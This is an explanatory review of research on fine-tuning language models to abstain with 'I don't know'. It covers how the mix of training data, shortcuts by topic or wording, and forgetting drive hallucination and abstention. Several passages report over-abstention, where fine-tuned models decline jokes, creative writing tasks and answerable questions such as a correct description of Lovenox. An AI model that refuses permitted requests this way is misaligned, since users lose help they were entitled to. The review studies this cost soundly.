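It did rise in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which used a different model and different questions, built from Wikidata facts. Half of the training facts were unknown to the model. When it was trained on the true answers to all of them, it answered every test question and got 43.0% right. When "I don't know" replaced the unknown answers, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to about 36 and false ones from 57 to about 22, which is an improvement for most purposes.

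Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the idea on a newer model and on longer responses. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 3 4B, on three versions of a dataset of general requests. All three versions had the same prompts and the same number of abstentions (302 out of 2,079 responses), but they differed in how many of the facts in the other responses the model could already recall. They then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people.

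| Stated facts that the model could recall | Biographies declined (of 500) | Claims supported in the rest | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |
| Half | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| All | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |

The blind-guess account fits this well. A confident paragraph full of facts that the model doesn't know is also an example of how to respond to unfamiliar material, so it competes with the abstentions. The model abstained often only when the data contained no such paragraphs. However, Becker and colleagues could not hold length constant, and the responses with only known facts contained more claims on average (16.5 against 12.6).

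The model that learned to decline more also made fewer true claims, and some of the declining was clearly misplaced. Another model in the study, trained on responses from which the researchers had removed unknown facts, declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of the 30 were creative writing tasks, which don't require knowledge of a particular person or event.

### Whose ignorance do the labels need to describe?

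Random labels are an extreme comparison. A more practical one uses labels based on what another model knows. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) did this with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. A question counted as known only if all ten sampled answers were correct. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on labels based on its own knowledge and, for comparison, on labels based on Mistral and on Baichuan 2, two other models with 7 billion parameters.

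Needless abstentions made up 19% of Llama's responses when it was trained on its own labels, 28% with Mistral's labels, and 36% with Baichuan's. The paper concludes that a model needs labels made for it. But the other models' data also contained more "I don't know" responses, which alone would make Llama abstain more.

A measure from signal detection theory can separate how readily a model abstains from how well it tells known questions from unknown ones:

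$$d' = z(\text{share of unknown questions declined}) - z(\text{share of known questions declined})$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Random abstention gives 0, however frequent it is. The values below follow from the paper's published figures.

| Source of the labels | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's own knowledge | 43% | 84% | 1.18 |
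| Mistral's knowledge | 61% | 92% | 1.13 |
| Baichuan's knowledge | 81% | 97% | 0.95 |

By this measure, Mistral's labels were nearly as good as Llama's own, and mainly made the model more cautious. Baichuan's were somewhat worse but still far better than random. This is probably because models of similar size learn many of the same well-known facts and miss many of the same obscure ones. The calculation assumes bell-shaped distributions, so small differences in $d'$ don't mean much. Still, the comparison suggests that labels can be useful without matching a model's knowledge exactly, as long as they are on questions that are hard for it.

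If training on questions that another model can't answer works almost as well, Llama may have learned to recognise questions that are hard for models in general, rather than to detect its own ignorance.

### Topic, wording and other shortcuts

Kang and colleagues took their test questions from the same collection as the training questions so that only familiarity would change. A model could therefore learn to abstain based on a question's topic instead of on whether it knows the answer. If Llama knows little about cricket, the matched training data will contain many cricket questions answered "I don't know". A model that simply abstains on cricket questions will then abstain more on unfamiliar questions, as the matched copy did. The random copy doesn't rule this out, because random labels remove any link with topic as well as any link with knowledge.

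In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested how far such a shortcut could go by trying to predict which questions Llama 3 8B would get wrong without using any information about Llama. They used a model with only 22.7 million parameters to turn each question's text into a list of numbers, then trained a classifier on those numbers. On ParaRel, a collection of factual questions, the classifier scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used Llama's own internal state did slightly better, scoring 0.89.

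When the test questions came from topics that were absent in training, the text-only score fell to 0.58 and the score from Llama's internal state fell to 0.70. The wider gap indicates that the internal state contains some information about what Llama knows, beyond the topic of the question. But most of the high score on familiar topics could be obtained from the question alone. ParaRel was the most extreme case. On four other collections of short factual questions, the text-only scores were between 0.67 and 0.70. These scores show how much a shortcut could explain, but not how much it did explain for Kang and colleagues, because TriviaQA was not among the collections and predicting errors isn't the same as training a model to abstain.

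A model can use the type of question as a shortcut in the same way. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, taught a small Qwen model facts about 2,000 of them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about birth years, death years, majors and universities. In one test, all the training questions of one type, such as majors, were about people the model had never encountered. The model's accuracy on that type fell by more than half for people it did know. When that type still included some questions about known people, accuracy fell gradually as the share of unknown people grew, then sharply once they dominated. When it included none, even a small number of unknown people reduced accuracy severely.

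The formula for $P(y \mid g)$ predicts this. When every question about a major concerns a stranger, the word "major" identifies the unfamiliar group perfectly, and the model can ignore the name. Dang and colleagues found that attention to the name did decline. They also rewrote some reasoning tasks to separate the effects of wording and meaning. Performance dropped by 17% to 19% on tasks worded like the ones with unknown facts, and by 6% to 7% on tasks worded differently. Whether the meaning was the same made little difference. This evidence is indirect because the models were trained to give answers rather than to abstain, but abstention would probably spread in the same way.

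Names can also mislead a model in the opposite direction, by making an unknown person seem known. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, also used invented people and controlled how strongly a surname predicted facts such as birthplace. They trained models to say "I don't know" about people missing from the pretraining data, and gave those people the same mix of names as everyone else. The stronger the link between surnames and facts, the less often the models abstained on unknown people. Larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better. When the surname alone suggests a plausible answer, the model has less reason to treat the person as unknown.

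A model can also learn to treat a question's layout as the cue to abstain. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) describes small models that were fine-tuned on multiple-choice examples and learned to pick an abstention option whenever one was offered, even when the question had an answer. Training on a mixture of formats avoided this.

Evidence that abstention carries over to new collections of questions is mixed. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* tested the model trained on its own TriviaQA labels on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The trained model either answered correctly or rightly abstained on 70% of them, compared with 61% when the model was only instructed to say "I don't know" if unsure. However, declining every question would have scored 75%, because the model reliably knew only a quarter of the answers. On questions about invented entities,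 the trained model abstained 98% of the time, compared with 92% with the instruction alone, but none of these questions had an answer, so the test can't measure needless abstentions.

Including both known and unknown questions of every topic and form is the obvious way to prevent these shortcuts, as Hu and colleagues did with their twins for false premises. This is harder for ignorance, because "Where was this poet born?" may need an answer for one poet and "I don't know" for another, and the model may represent the two questions almost identically. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) found many such pairs in matched training data, with similar internal representations but opposite responses, and linked them to over-abstention. Mixing the labels within a topic removes the shortcut but creates more of these conflicting pairs, and a model that only weakly distinguishes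 the poets it knows from those it doesn't will sometimes abstain on both.

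## Why do the other training examples decide whether the "I don't know" examples work?

Fine-tuning data is mostly ordinary helpful responses, with a small share of abstentions, and the ordinary responses also teach a model what to do when it lacks an answer. In the biography test by Becker and colleagues, a model trained on the same abstentions learned to decline often if it could recall the facts in the other training responses, and almost never if it couldn't. Schulman had warned in his 2023 lecture that training on correct answers could do this kind of harm.

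### Correct answers that teach guessing

According to The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as holding a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on it. Suppose one training example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so it learns to answer from stored information. Suppose another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer *Solo*. If the model never encountered the film in pretraining, it learns to give a title without any basis for it.

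The opposite mismatch is also harmful. If the model knows the film but the training response is "I don't know", it learns to withhold what it knows.

Fact-checking the data won't find either problem. *Solo* is correct, and the person who wrote it down could have looked it up, but they can't see whether a particular model has learned that fact. A stronger model that writes training data has the same limitation, and many developers use one, following the recipe of Alpaca, a small model fine-tuned on the output of a larger one. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has learned facts that the small model hasn't.

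Goldberg (2023) developed this into a general case against pure imitation. He applied it only to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, not to summarising a supplied text or writing a story. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but not very useful because it doesn't carry over to other questions. Or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Training a model to copy a GPT model's answers can also teach it to abstain on questions that it could have answered but the GPT model couldn't.

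Goldberg also argued more generally, from learning theory, that a careless demonstrator can mislead a learner by leaving out important examples, whereas a learner that receives scores for its own answers can discover its mistakes.

His claim that the argument about missing knowledge "provably holds" is too strong. The argument assumes that developers don't know what the model has learned, but they can find out a good deal by asking it questions. It also takes experiments to find out whether the model memorises or generalises.

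### Copying someone who knows more

A little probability shows why the made-up answers sound so confident. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ the response, and let $h$ be whatever the writer of the response knew and the model doesn't. The model sees only $x$, so the best it can do at imitating the writer is to average over the possible values of $h$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid x)$$

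Sampling from this distribution is the same as picking a value of $h$ at random, weighted by plausibility, and then responding exactly like someone who knew it to be true. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a training question about when John Estes was born, with the answer 1987. The writer knew the year and had no reason to hedge. A model that has never heard of Estes learns to give a plausible year for any unknown person without hedging.

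The result has the same form as the "blind guess" of Kang and colleagues, which is the average response to unfamiliar questions in training. It also applies to more than factual questions. Suppose a model learns from a person who is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator. The model will use the calculator just as rarely, even if its own arithmetic is much worse. If the person is worse at arithmetic than the model, the model will use the calculator too often. In either case, a user can't tell from the model's output that this has happened.

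The formula describes a model that imitates its training data perfectly, so it doesn't predict how far or how quickly real fine-tuning moves a model in this direction.

### Adding facts that the model lacks

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* measured the harm by varying the share of unknown facts while keeping the training set the same size. The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions about Wikidata facts, such as where a place is. They asked each question with ten prompts and collected 17 responses per prompt, one generated by choosing the most probable token at every step and 16 by random sampling. A fact counted as unknown only if all 170 responses were wrong.

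The harm appeared late in training. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on new questions was usually at its best, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples at this stage made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the training facts were unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% when all of them were. The model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions that the base model had answered correctly with all ten prompts.

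A simple equation fitted the results across all the mixtures and training lengths:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. The predicted accuracy is 44.2% after the model learns a full set of known examples and 28.6% after it learns a full set of unknown ones.

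Training on unknown facts also harmed answers to kinds of question that were absent from training, although the coefficient for unknown facts shrank from −8.3 to −3.0. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned, in general, to give answers that were not based on what it knew.

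Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" also prevented the late decline. After 50 passes, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8%, though the share it answered had fallen to 55.6%.

Training only on the facts the base model knew best did not give the best results either. A model trained on facts that the base model had got right with every prompt scored 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for one trained on facts it had got right with only some prompts. Training on these less secure facts helped the model answer other questions that the base model got right only some of the time.

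These results support Schulman's warning, but they come from a single model and don't measure quite what he described. Except for the version with "I don't know" labels, every version of the model answered every question, so it was guessing at unknown ones from the start. Accuracy fell because these versions began to miss questions they used to get right.

### Checking every claim in a response

Becker and colleagues tested the effect on abstention itself, using ordinary requests and longer responses. First they had to find out which claims in a response their model could recall. They called their method Recall Rewrite and applied it to 3,467 prompts and responses from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection. For each response, they

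1. split it into separate claims and set aside any that need no stored knowledge, such as a conclusion that follows from the prompt;
2. wrote five questions about each remaining claim;
3. had the base model answer every question twice;
4. labelled each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither;
5. rewrote the response without the claims that the model had failed to recall, or replaced it with an abstention if too little remained.

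OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did everything except answer the questions. For question $j$, let $e_j$ be the number of answers that support the claim and $d_j$ the number that contradict it. The model counts as knowing the claim if

$$\#\{j : e_j \geq 1\} \geq 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{j : d_j \geq 1\} \leq 2$$

At least two questions must get a supporting answer, and at most two may get a contradicting one. The first condition guards against a question that gives the answer away. The second allows for vague questions that have several right answers.

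Qwen 3 4B failed to recall 8,199 of the 39,853 claims that required knowledge, or 21%. One response correctly gave dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. The model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, all ten times, so Recall Rewrite removed the true claim. Another response correctly identified a lyric as part of the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The model gave U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times, so Recall Rewrite changed the response to "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

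The labels contain mistakes. The model gave the right year for Warsaw becoming the Polish capital in nine answers out of ten. Recall Rewrite removed the claim anyway, because the questions also asked for the city and three of the answers named the wrong city. About one in five of the removed claims had no contradicting answer and were removed because too few answers supported them.

### The same abstentions with different company

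In the biography test, the model declined 214 requests when it could recall all the claims in the other training examples, 13 when it could recall half of them, and 4 when it could recall none. On 500 requests about other topics, such as software and places, it declined 97, 45 and 22, respectively.

Nearly all of the drop on biographies came between the first two versions. The model could recall 79% of the claims in the original Open Assistant responses, a share between those of these two versions. Becker and colleagues didn't combine the original responses with the 302 abstentions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would occur with ordinary data.

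The versions also differed in claims per response, but another experiment suggests that this matters little. It varied how strictly Recall Rewrite filtered claims while keeping the number of abstentions at 100. One filter left 16.5 claims per response, and the resulting model declined 66 biographies. With a stricter filter that left 13.9, the model declined 65. Models trained with other filters declined between 34 and 40, with no clear relation to length or strictness, so results on this scale vary a good deal.

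The number of abstentions does matter once the other responses are clean. With the same filter and about the same number of other responses, the model declined to write 66 biographies after training on 100 abstentions and 252 after training on 302.

Cleaning the other responses may not be enough without the "I don't know" examples. Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with two earlier methods. UNIT removes claims that the model assigns a low probability, and FLAME replaces factual responses with ones written by the base model itself.

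| Training data for Qwen 3 4B | Biographies declined (of 500) | Claims supported in the rest | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 |
| UNIT | 3 | 45.1% | 5,043 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 |

UNIT made the model's claims more reliable but didn't make it decline more often. FLAME didn't help, probably because the base model's own responses contain made-up claims. Training on the much larger Tülu 3 collection didn't solve the problem either. The resulting model declined only one biography, and only 34.4% of its claims had support.

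Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the training examples that most affect abstention. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's responses would change if one training example counted slightly more. In one example that appeared to discourage abstention, a user asked whether the model knew two obscure pieces of music, and the reply confidently compared them.

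In four open models, rewriting the responses to the selected 2.5% of the data as abstentions increased abstention more than rewriting random responses did. Deleting the examples that seemed to discourage abstention had weak and inconsistent effects. This counts against the simplest version of the mismatch argument, in which removing bad examples should be enough. But the other 97.5% of the data presumably still contained many unfamiliar facts, and a half-clean dataset produced little abstention in Becker and colleagues' test.

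### Were the abstentions in the right places?

For the 252 people whose biographies the model declined to write, Becker and colleagues checked what a comparison model, trained on the original responses, had written. For 224 of them, less than 40% of the comparison model's claims were true. It had described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who competed in Eurovision. Of its 252 biographies, only the one of the Brazilian president Lula da Silva was mostly right. The abstentions were less accurate on the broader set of topics. The model declined 55 of those requests, and the comparison model's answers were mostly wrong for 31 of them and mostly right for 8. For example, the model declined to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although all 21 claims in the comparison model's description were correct.

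The results were worse on UnknownBench, a test that mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones. It has three parts: the false premises of FalseQA, questions about invented concepts, and real questions with a noun replaced by an invented word. Half of the questions in each part had an answer. If $R$ is the recall of abstention and $P$ its precision, then the share of answerable questions that the model declined is

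$$f = R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

The table applies this formula to the published figures. It also gives $d'$, calculated as before.

| Test | Training data | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Original responses | 57% | 12% | 1.37 |
| False premises | Recall Rewrite | 64% | 23% | 1.12 |
| Invented concepts | Original responses | 44% | 12% | 1.04 |
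| Invented concepts | Recall Rewrite | 66% | 27% | 1.05 |
| Replaced nouns | Original responses | 51% | 24% | 0.72 |
| Replaced nouns | Recall Rewrite | 79% | 47% | 0.88 |

Recall Rewrite mostly made the model more willing to abstain, roughly doubling the share of answerable questions that it declined. Measured by $d'$, the model became slightly better at separating questions with replaced nouns from answerable ones, no better with invented concepts and somewhat worse with false premises.

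Some of those extra abstentions may have been justified. A question counts as "answerable" if an answer exists, even if a model with 4 billion parameters doesn't know it. A model that abstains when it doesn't know the answer should decline many real but obscure questions, and this test counts all of those abstentions as errors. This explanation is weakest for false premises, where the answerable questions are easy.

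Unnecessary abstentions on creative tasks accounted for the whole drop in the instruction-following score, since the two models did equally well on the other prompts. The training data helps explain these abstentions. GPT-5 mini had sometimes replaced a response with an abstention when it shouldn't have. In 7 of the 302 cases it had removed no claims, and in 114 it had removed at most a quarter of the claims that required knowledge. As a result, the data included abstentions in reply to "Tell me a funny joke!" and a simple logic puzzle about pizza. A rule against abstaining when no claims have been removed would prevent the clearest of these mistakes.

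Users also get less information. The number of supported claims in the biographies fell by about half, partly because the model declined to write many of them and partly because it wrote less in the rest. When both models wrote a biography, the average number of true claims fell from 14.7 to 10.3 and the number of false ones from 15.6 to 8.0. This is a clear improvement for someone checking facts, but about 44% of what the retrained model asserted was still false, so its biographies aren't safe to rely on.

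### What happens in later stages of training

Commercial chatbots get more training after supervised fine-tuning, and this might remove the effect of the other examples. Becker and colleagues looked at OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published versions from three stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Becker and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model themselves, with and without Recall Rewrite.

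| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Biographies declined (of 500) | Claims supported in the rest | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 30.7% | 4,638 |
| After preference optimisation | 200 | 45.7% | 5,230 |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 51.8% | 4,860 |
| Original Open Assistant responses | 3 | 37.3% | 5,347 |
| Recall Rewrite | 120 | 47.3% | 3,730 |

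Preference optimisation made the biggest difference. After it, the model declined far more biographies without making fewer true claims. Recall Rewrite achieved a similar share of supported claims from imitation alone, but lost many true ones. On the broader set of topics it had the highest share of all five versions, 82.7% compared with 78.5% for the finished OLMo model. The two sets of models used different data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of each stage, but it does show that later training can produce abstentions that supervised fine-tuning failed to teach. Later training can also make abstention less likely. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found that after reinforcement learning rewarded responses containing a model's own false statements, models became 7.23% less likely on average to abstain on those statements.

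### Learning to guess, or forgetting?

Unfamiliar answers in training might also do harm by overwriting what the model already knows, as Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning, so their experiments measure lost knowledge, not whether a model abstains on questions it could never answer.

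Researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tested it on other facts it knew. Its accuracy on the test reached 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models showed the same pattern, with losses of 11 to 12 points.

To find the cause, they invented places, assigned them to real countries and varied only the names. Some names, such as "Bergadena" (a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena), resembled real ones, while others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Its accuracy on known places fell by as much as 39 points with a million realistic names, but by no more than 4 with random identifiers.

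Mixing random characters into the realistic names produced intermediate results. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose with the similarity between the base model's internal representations of the invented and real places:

| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, with two random parts | 0.58 | 3.8 |
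| Realistic, with one random part | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as an associative memory. It represents each subject by a vector $k$ and each possible answer by a vector $u$. If one training step teaches the model that a new subject has the answer $a$, the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject changes by approximately

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

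where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random identifier has less in common with Milan, so the last factor is small and the old answer barely changes.

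This explains the falling accuracy in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* better than a general habit of guessing does. Both sets of invented names exposed the model to the same number of unknown facts, but only one did serious damage. Unrelated kinds of question were harmed less, which also fits, because their subjects would overlap less. In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers. The model saw the same unknown facts but learned just 1% of them, and its accuracy on known facts stayed at 93%. So storing the new facts caused the damage, and seeing confident answers to unfamiliar questions wasn't enough to cause it.

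The names don't completely rule out learned behaviour, however. A random identifier is an obvious cue, so a model could learn to treat such strings differently without changing how it answers questions about real cities. Dang and colleagues found something similar with question types, as the damage was worst for a type that appeared only with unknown people. Both explanations would predict spillover to similar-looking questions.

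Abstention rates are better evidence of whether unfamiliar facts make a model forget what it knows or teach it to answer regardless. If these facts only caused forgetting, the model would know less and should have at least as much reason to say "I don't know". Instead, Becker and colleagues found that abstentions nearly disappeared as the unfamiliar facts increased. There is also little sign of forgetting in their data. When they replaced the remaining known claims with unknown ones, reducing the share of known claims from half to none, the proportion of supported claims in biographies stayed almost the same. They made only five passes through the data, and the PaLM experiment suggests that a model stores few new facts that early. Teaching a model to answer regardless seems to take less training than damaging what it knows.

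Both effects are probably real, and fixing one may not fix the other. Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting with self-distillation, which penalises the model when its predictions move away from those of a frozen copy of itself. The model learned almost as many new facts as it did without self-distillation, but its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. On 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak instead of 7.4. But self-distillation doesn't teach the model to abstain, because the training data still contains an answer to every question.

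Liu and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch itself by teaching the model the missing facts before the skill of using them. They put the facts in a small add-on module and froze it, then trained a second module to write biographies or answer questions. Because the model already had the facts it needed, this training didn't push the second module to invent them. They then discarded the first module and kept the second. This worked even when the facts were about fictitious people, and the resulting models were more accurate about real people and medical topics than models trained with existing methods. The approach can also include abstention, because the researchers choose which fictitious facts to teach and therefore know which questions should get "I don't know".

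## Can the examples be matched to what a particular model knows?

Developers can't choose which facts a model learns in pretraining, but they can test whether it knows the answer to a question before choosing the training response. This addresses the problem Schulman saw, that the people who write the examples don't know what the model knows. Seven months after his lecture, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) built a training method on such tests in *R-Tuning*, and later work on abstention often uses that method as the baseline.

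### Testing the model before labelling

Zhang and colleagues

1. asked the pretrained model each training question once;
2. compared its answer with the correct one;
3. wrote a training response that gave the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong;
4. fine-tuned the model on all the responses for one pass.

One question was where Blaine Willenborg was born. A model that got this wrong would train on "Miami", followed by "I am unsure". This still trains the model to give answers it doesn't know, but also to mark them as guesses. A needless "I am unsure" harms the user less than a needless "I don't know", because the user still gets the answer.

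The researchers trained three early open models on 5,575 factual questions from ParaRel or 2,448 exam questions from MMLU, and kept about half of the topics in each collection out of training. They scored the models by average precision, which ranks answers from most to least confident:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{answer } k \text{ is right}} P(k)$$

Here $C$ is the number of right answers and $P(k)$ is the share of right answers among the top $k$. Suppose a model gets two of four questions right. It scores 100% if it is most confident about those two, and $(1/3 + 2/4)/2 \approx 42\%$ if it is least confident about them. A random ranking scores close to the model's accuracy, so the measure also rises when a model gets more answers right.

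| Test questions | Model | Plain fine-tuning | R-Tuning | R-Tuning, entropy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar topics | OpenLLaMA 3B | 92.89 | 93.23 | 93.33 |
| | LLaMA 7B | 93.32 | 93.64 | 94.39 |
| | LLaMA 13B | 94.00 | 94.44 | 95.39 |
| ParaRel, new topics | OpenLLaMA 3B | 68.42 | 69.41 | 71.98 |
| | LLaMA 7B | 78.08 | 74.61 | 76.44 |
| | LLaMA 13B | 64.12 | 77.30 | 80.87 |
| MMLU, familiar topics | OpenLLaMA 3B | 24.19 | 24.96 | 24.60 |
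| | LLaMA 7B | 58.16 | 59.05 | 64.69 |
| | LLaMA 13B | 51.93 | 68.87 | 66.00 |
| MMLU, new topics | OpenLLaMA 3B | 26.08 | 24.75 | 25.52 |
| | LLaMA 7B | 66.38 | 68.69 | 67.70 |
| | LLaMA 13B | 67.38 | 77.41 | 72.66 |

R-Tuning beat plain fine-tuning in 10 of the 12 comparisons, though by less than half a point on familiar ParaRel topics. It lost with LLaMA 7B on new ParaRel topics, 74.61 to 78.08. Its other loss, with OpenLLaMA on new MMLU topics, means little because that model got about a quarter of the four-option questions right, about the same as guessing.

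The three large gains, of 10 to 17 points, all came from LLaMA 13B. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works better in larger models. But in two of the three cases, plain fine-tuning gave the 13B model a lower score than the 7B model, so part of the gain comes from a weak baseline.

The last column shows a version that sorts the questions without checking the model's answers. It samples ten answers to each question and measures how much they vary:

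$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of samples that give answer $j$. This entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ if they all differ. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". This did better than sorting by correctness in all six ParaRel comparisons but in only two of the six on MMLU.

The entropy version can't detect a confident error. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero, so the training response is "Canberra" followed by "I am sure". This trains the model to say it is sure about a question it gets wrong.

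Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the training was worth doing. They asked a plainly fine-tuned model each test question ten times and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as its confidence. The entropy version of R-Tuning beat this method in all 12 comparisons, but that is less impressive because plain fine-tuning without the repeated sampling also beat it in 8 of them.

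Models trained with R-Tuning declined 87% to 99% of the unanswerable questions from three datasets, compared with 1% to 35% after plain fine-tuning. The test included no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

### The cost in right answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answers a model didn't know with expressions such as "It is not known". Per 100 questions on familiar ParaRel topics, LLaMA 13B trained this way gave about 38 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The model gave 42 right answers before any fine-tuning, and 67 right and 33 wrong after plain fine-tuning. The abstaining version therefore gave nearly as many right answers as the original model, but missed many that plain fine-tuning would have enabled it to give.

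The loss was larger on MMLU, where LLaMA 7B answered fewer than 10 of every 100 questions on familiar topics and got about 4 right, compared with 33 right after plain fine-tuning.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* reports similar losses from sorting questions by correctness. The share of right answers fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. The paper identifies two causes:

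- Similar questions get opposite labels, as when a model knows where one poet was born but not another.
- The model changes during training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the MMLU questions that it already answered most reliably. Of the questions to which it had given the right answer a probability below 50%, 69% improved. The "I don't know" labels still describe the model as it was before.

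An improved probability doesn't always make a question answerable, so the 69% overstates how many labels go out of date. But the ParaRel results show that the problem can be large.

The proposed remedy, CRaFT, drops the examples most likely to cause these conflicts. It

1. measures how often the model is right on each question and how much its answers agree;
2. fine-tunes a trial copy on the questions that the model answers best;
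3. measures the copy in the same way, and drops any unknown question on which it has not got worse;
4. keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent answers;
5. fine-tunes the original model on what remains.

The fourth step separates the two groups more clearly, but it also removes confident errors before uncertain ones. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" every time, that question is among the first removed.

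The paper rates each method with a score that simplifies to

$$\text{score} = R - \frac{R_0}{W_0}\,W$$

where $R$ and $W$ are the percentages of right and wrong answers after training, and $R_0$ and $W_0$ are those of the original model. Abstaining at random lowers $R$ and $W$ in proportion and scores zero. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, which learned to abstain on MMLU for the MMLU test and on TriviaQA for the other two:

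| Test | Method | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0 |
| | Instruction to say "I don't know" | 50.0% | 17.0% | 15.6 |
| | Labels by correctness | 63.9% | 21.6% | 20.4 |
| | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 34.0 |
| TriviaQA | Original model | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0 |
| | Instruction to say "I don't know" | 53.9% | 20.8% | 12.0 |
| | Labels by correctness | 45.4% | 13.2% | 18.8 |
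| | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 21.5 |
| Natural Questions | Original model | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0 |
| | Instruction to say "I don't know" | 31.1% | 38.6% | 5.0 |
| | Labels by correctness | 17.2% | 25.6% | −0.1 |
| | CRaFT | 19.0% | 27.5% | 0.4 |

CRaFT had the best score on MMLU and TriviaQA, but by giving fewer wrong answers rather than more right ones. Although it was meant to reduce over-abstention, it gave fewer right answers than labeling by correctness did in seven of the eight comparisons across two models and four tests.

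On Natural Questions, Llama 3 scored near zero after either kind of training, about what it would have scored by abstaining at random. A plain instruction worked better. But the training also reduced how many questions the model could answer, so the near-zero scores don't show that its abstentions were random.

The mix of training data probably caused some of the over-abstention. Four of every five examples had the response "I don't know", although Llama 3 could answer about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions. Suppose the model can't tell the questions in some group apart, and knows a share $\kappa$ of them. If it knows a share $K$ of all questions, and the researchers sample the known and unknown ones at random to get this mix, the model learns to abstain on the group with probability

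$$\frac{0.8\,\dfrac{1-\kappa}{1-K}}{0.2\,\dfrac{\kappa}{K} + 0.8\,\dfrac{1-\kappa}{1-K}}$$

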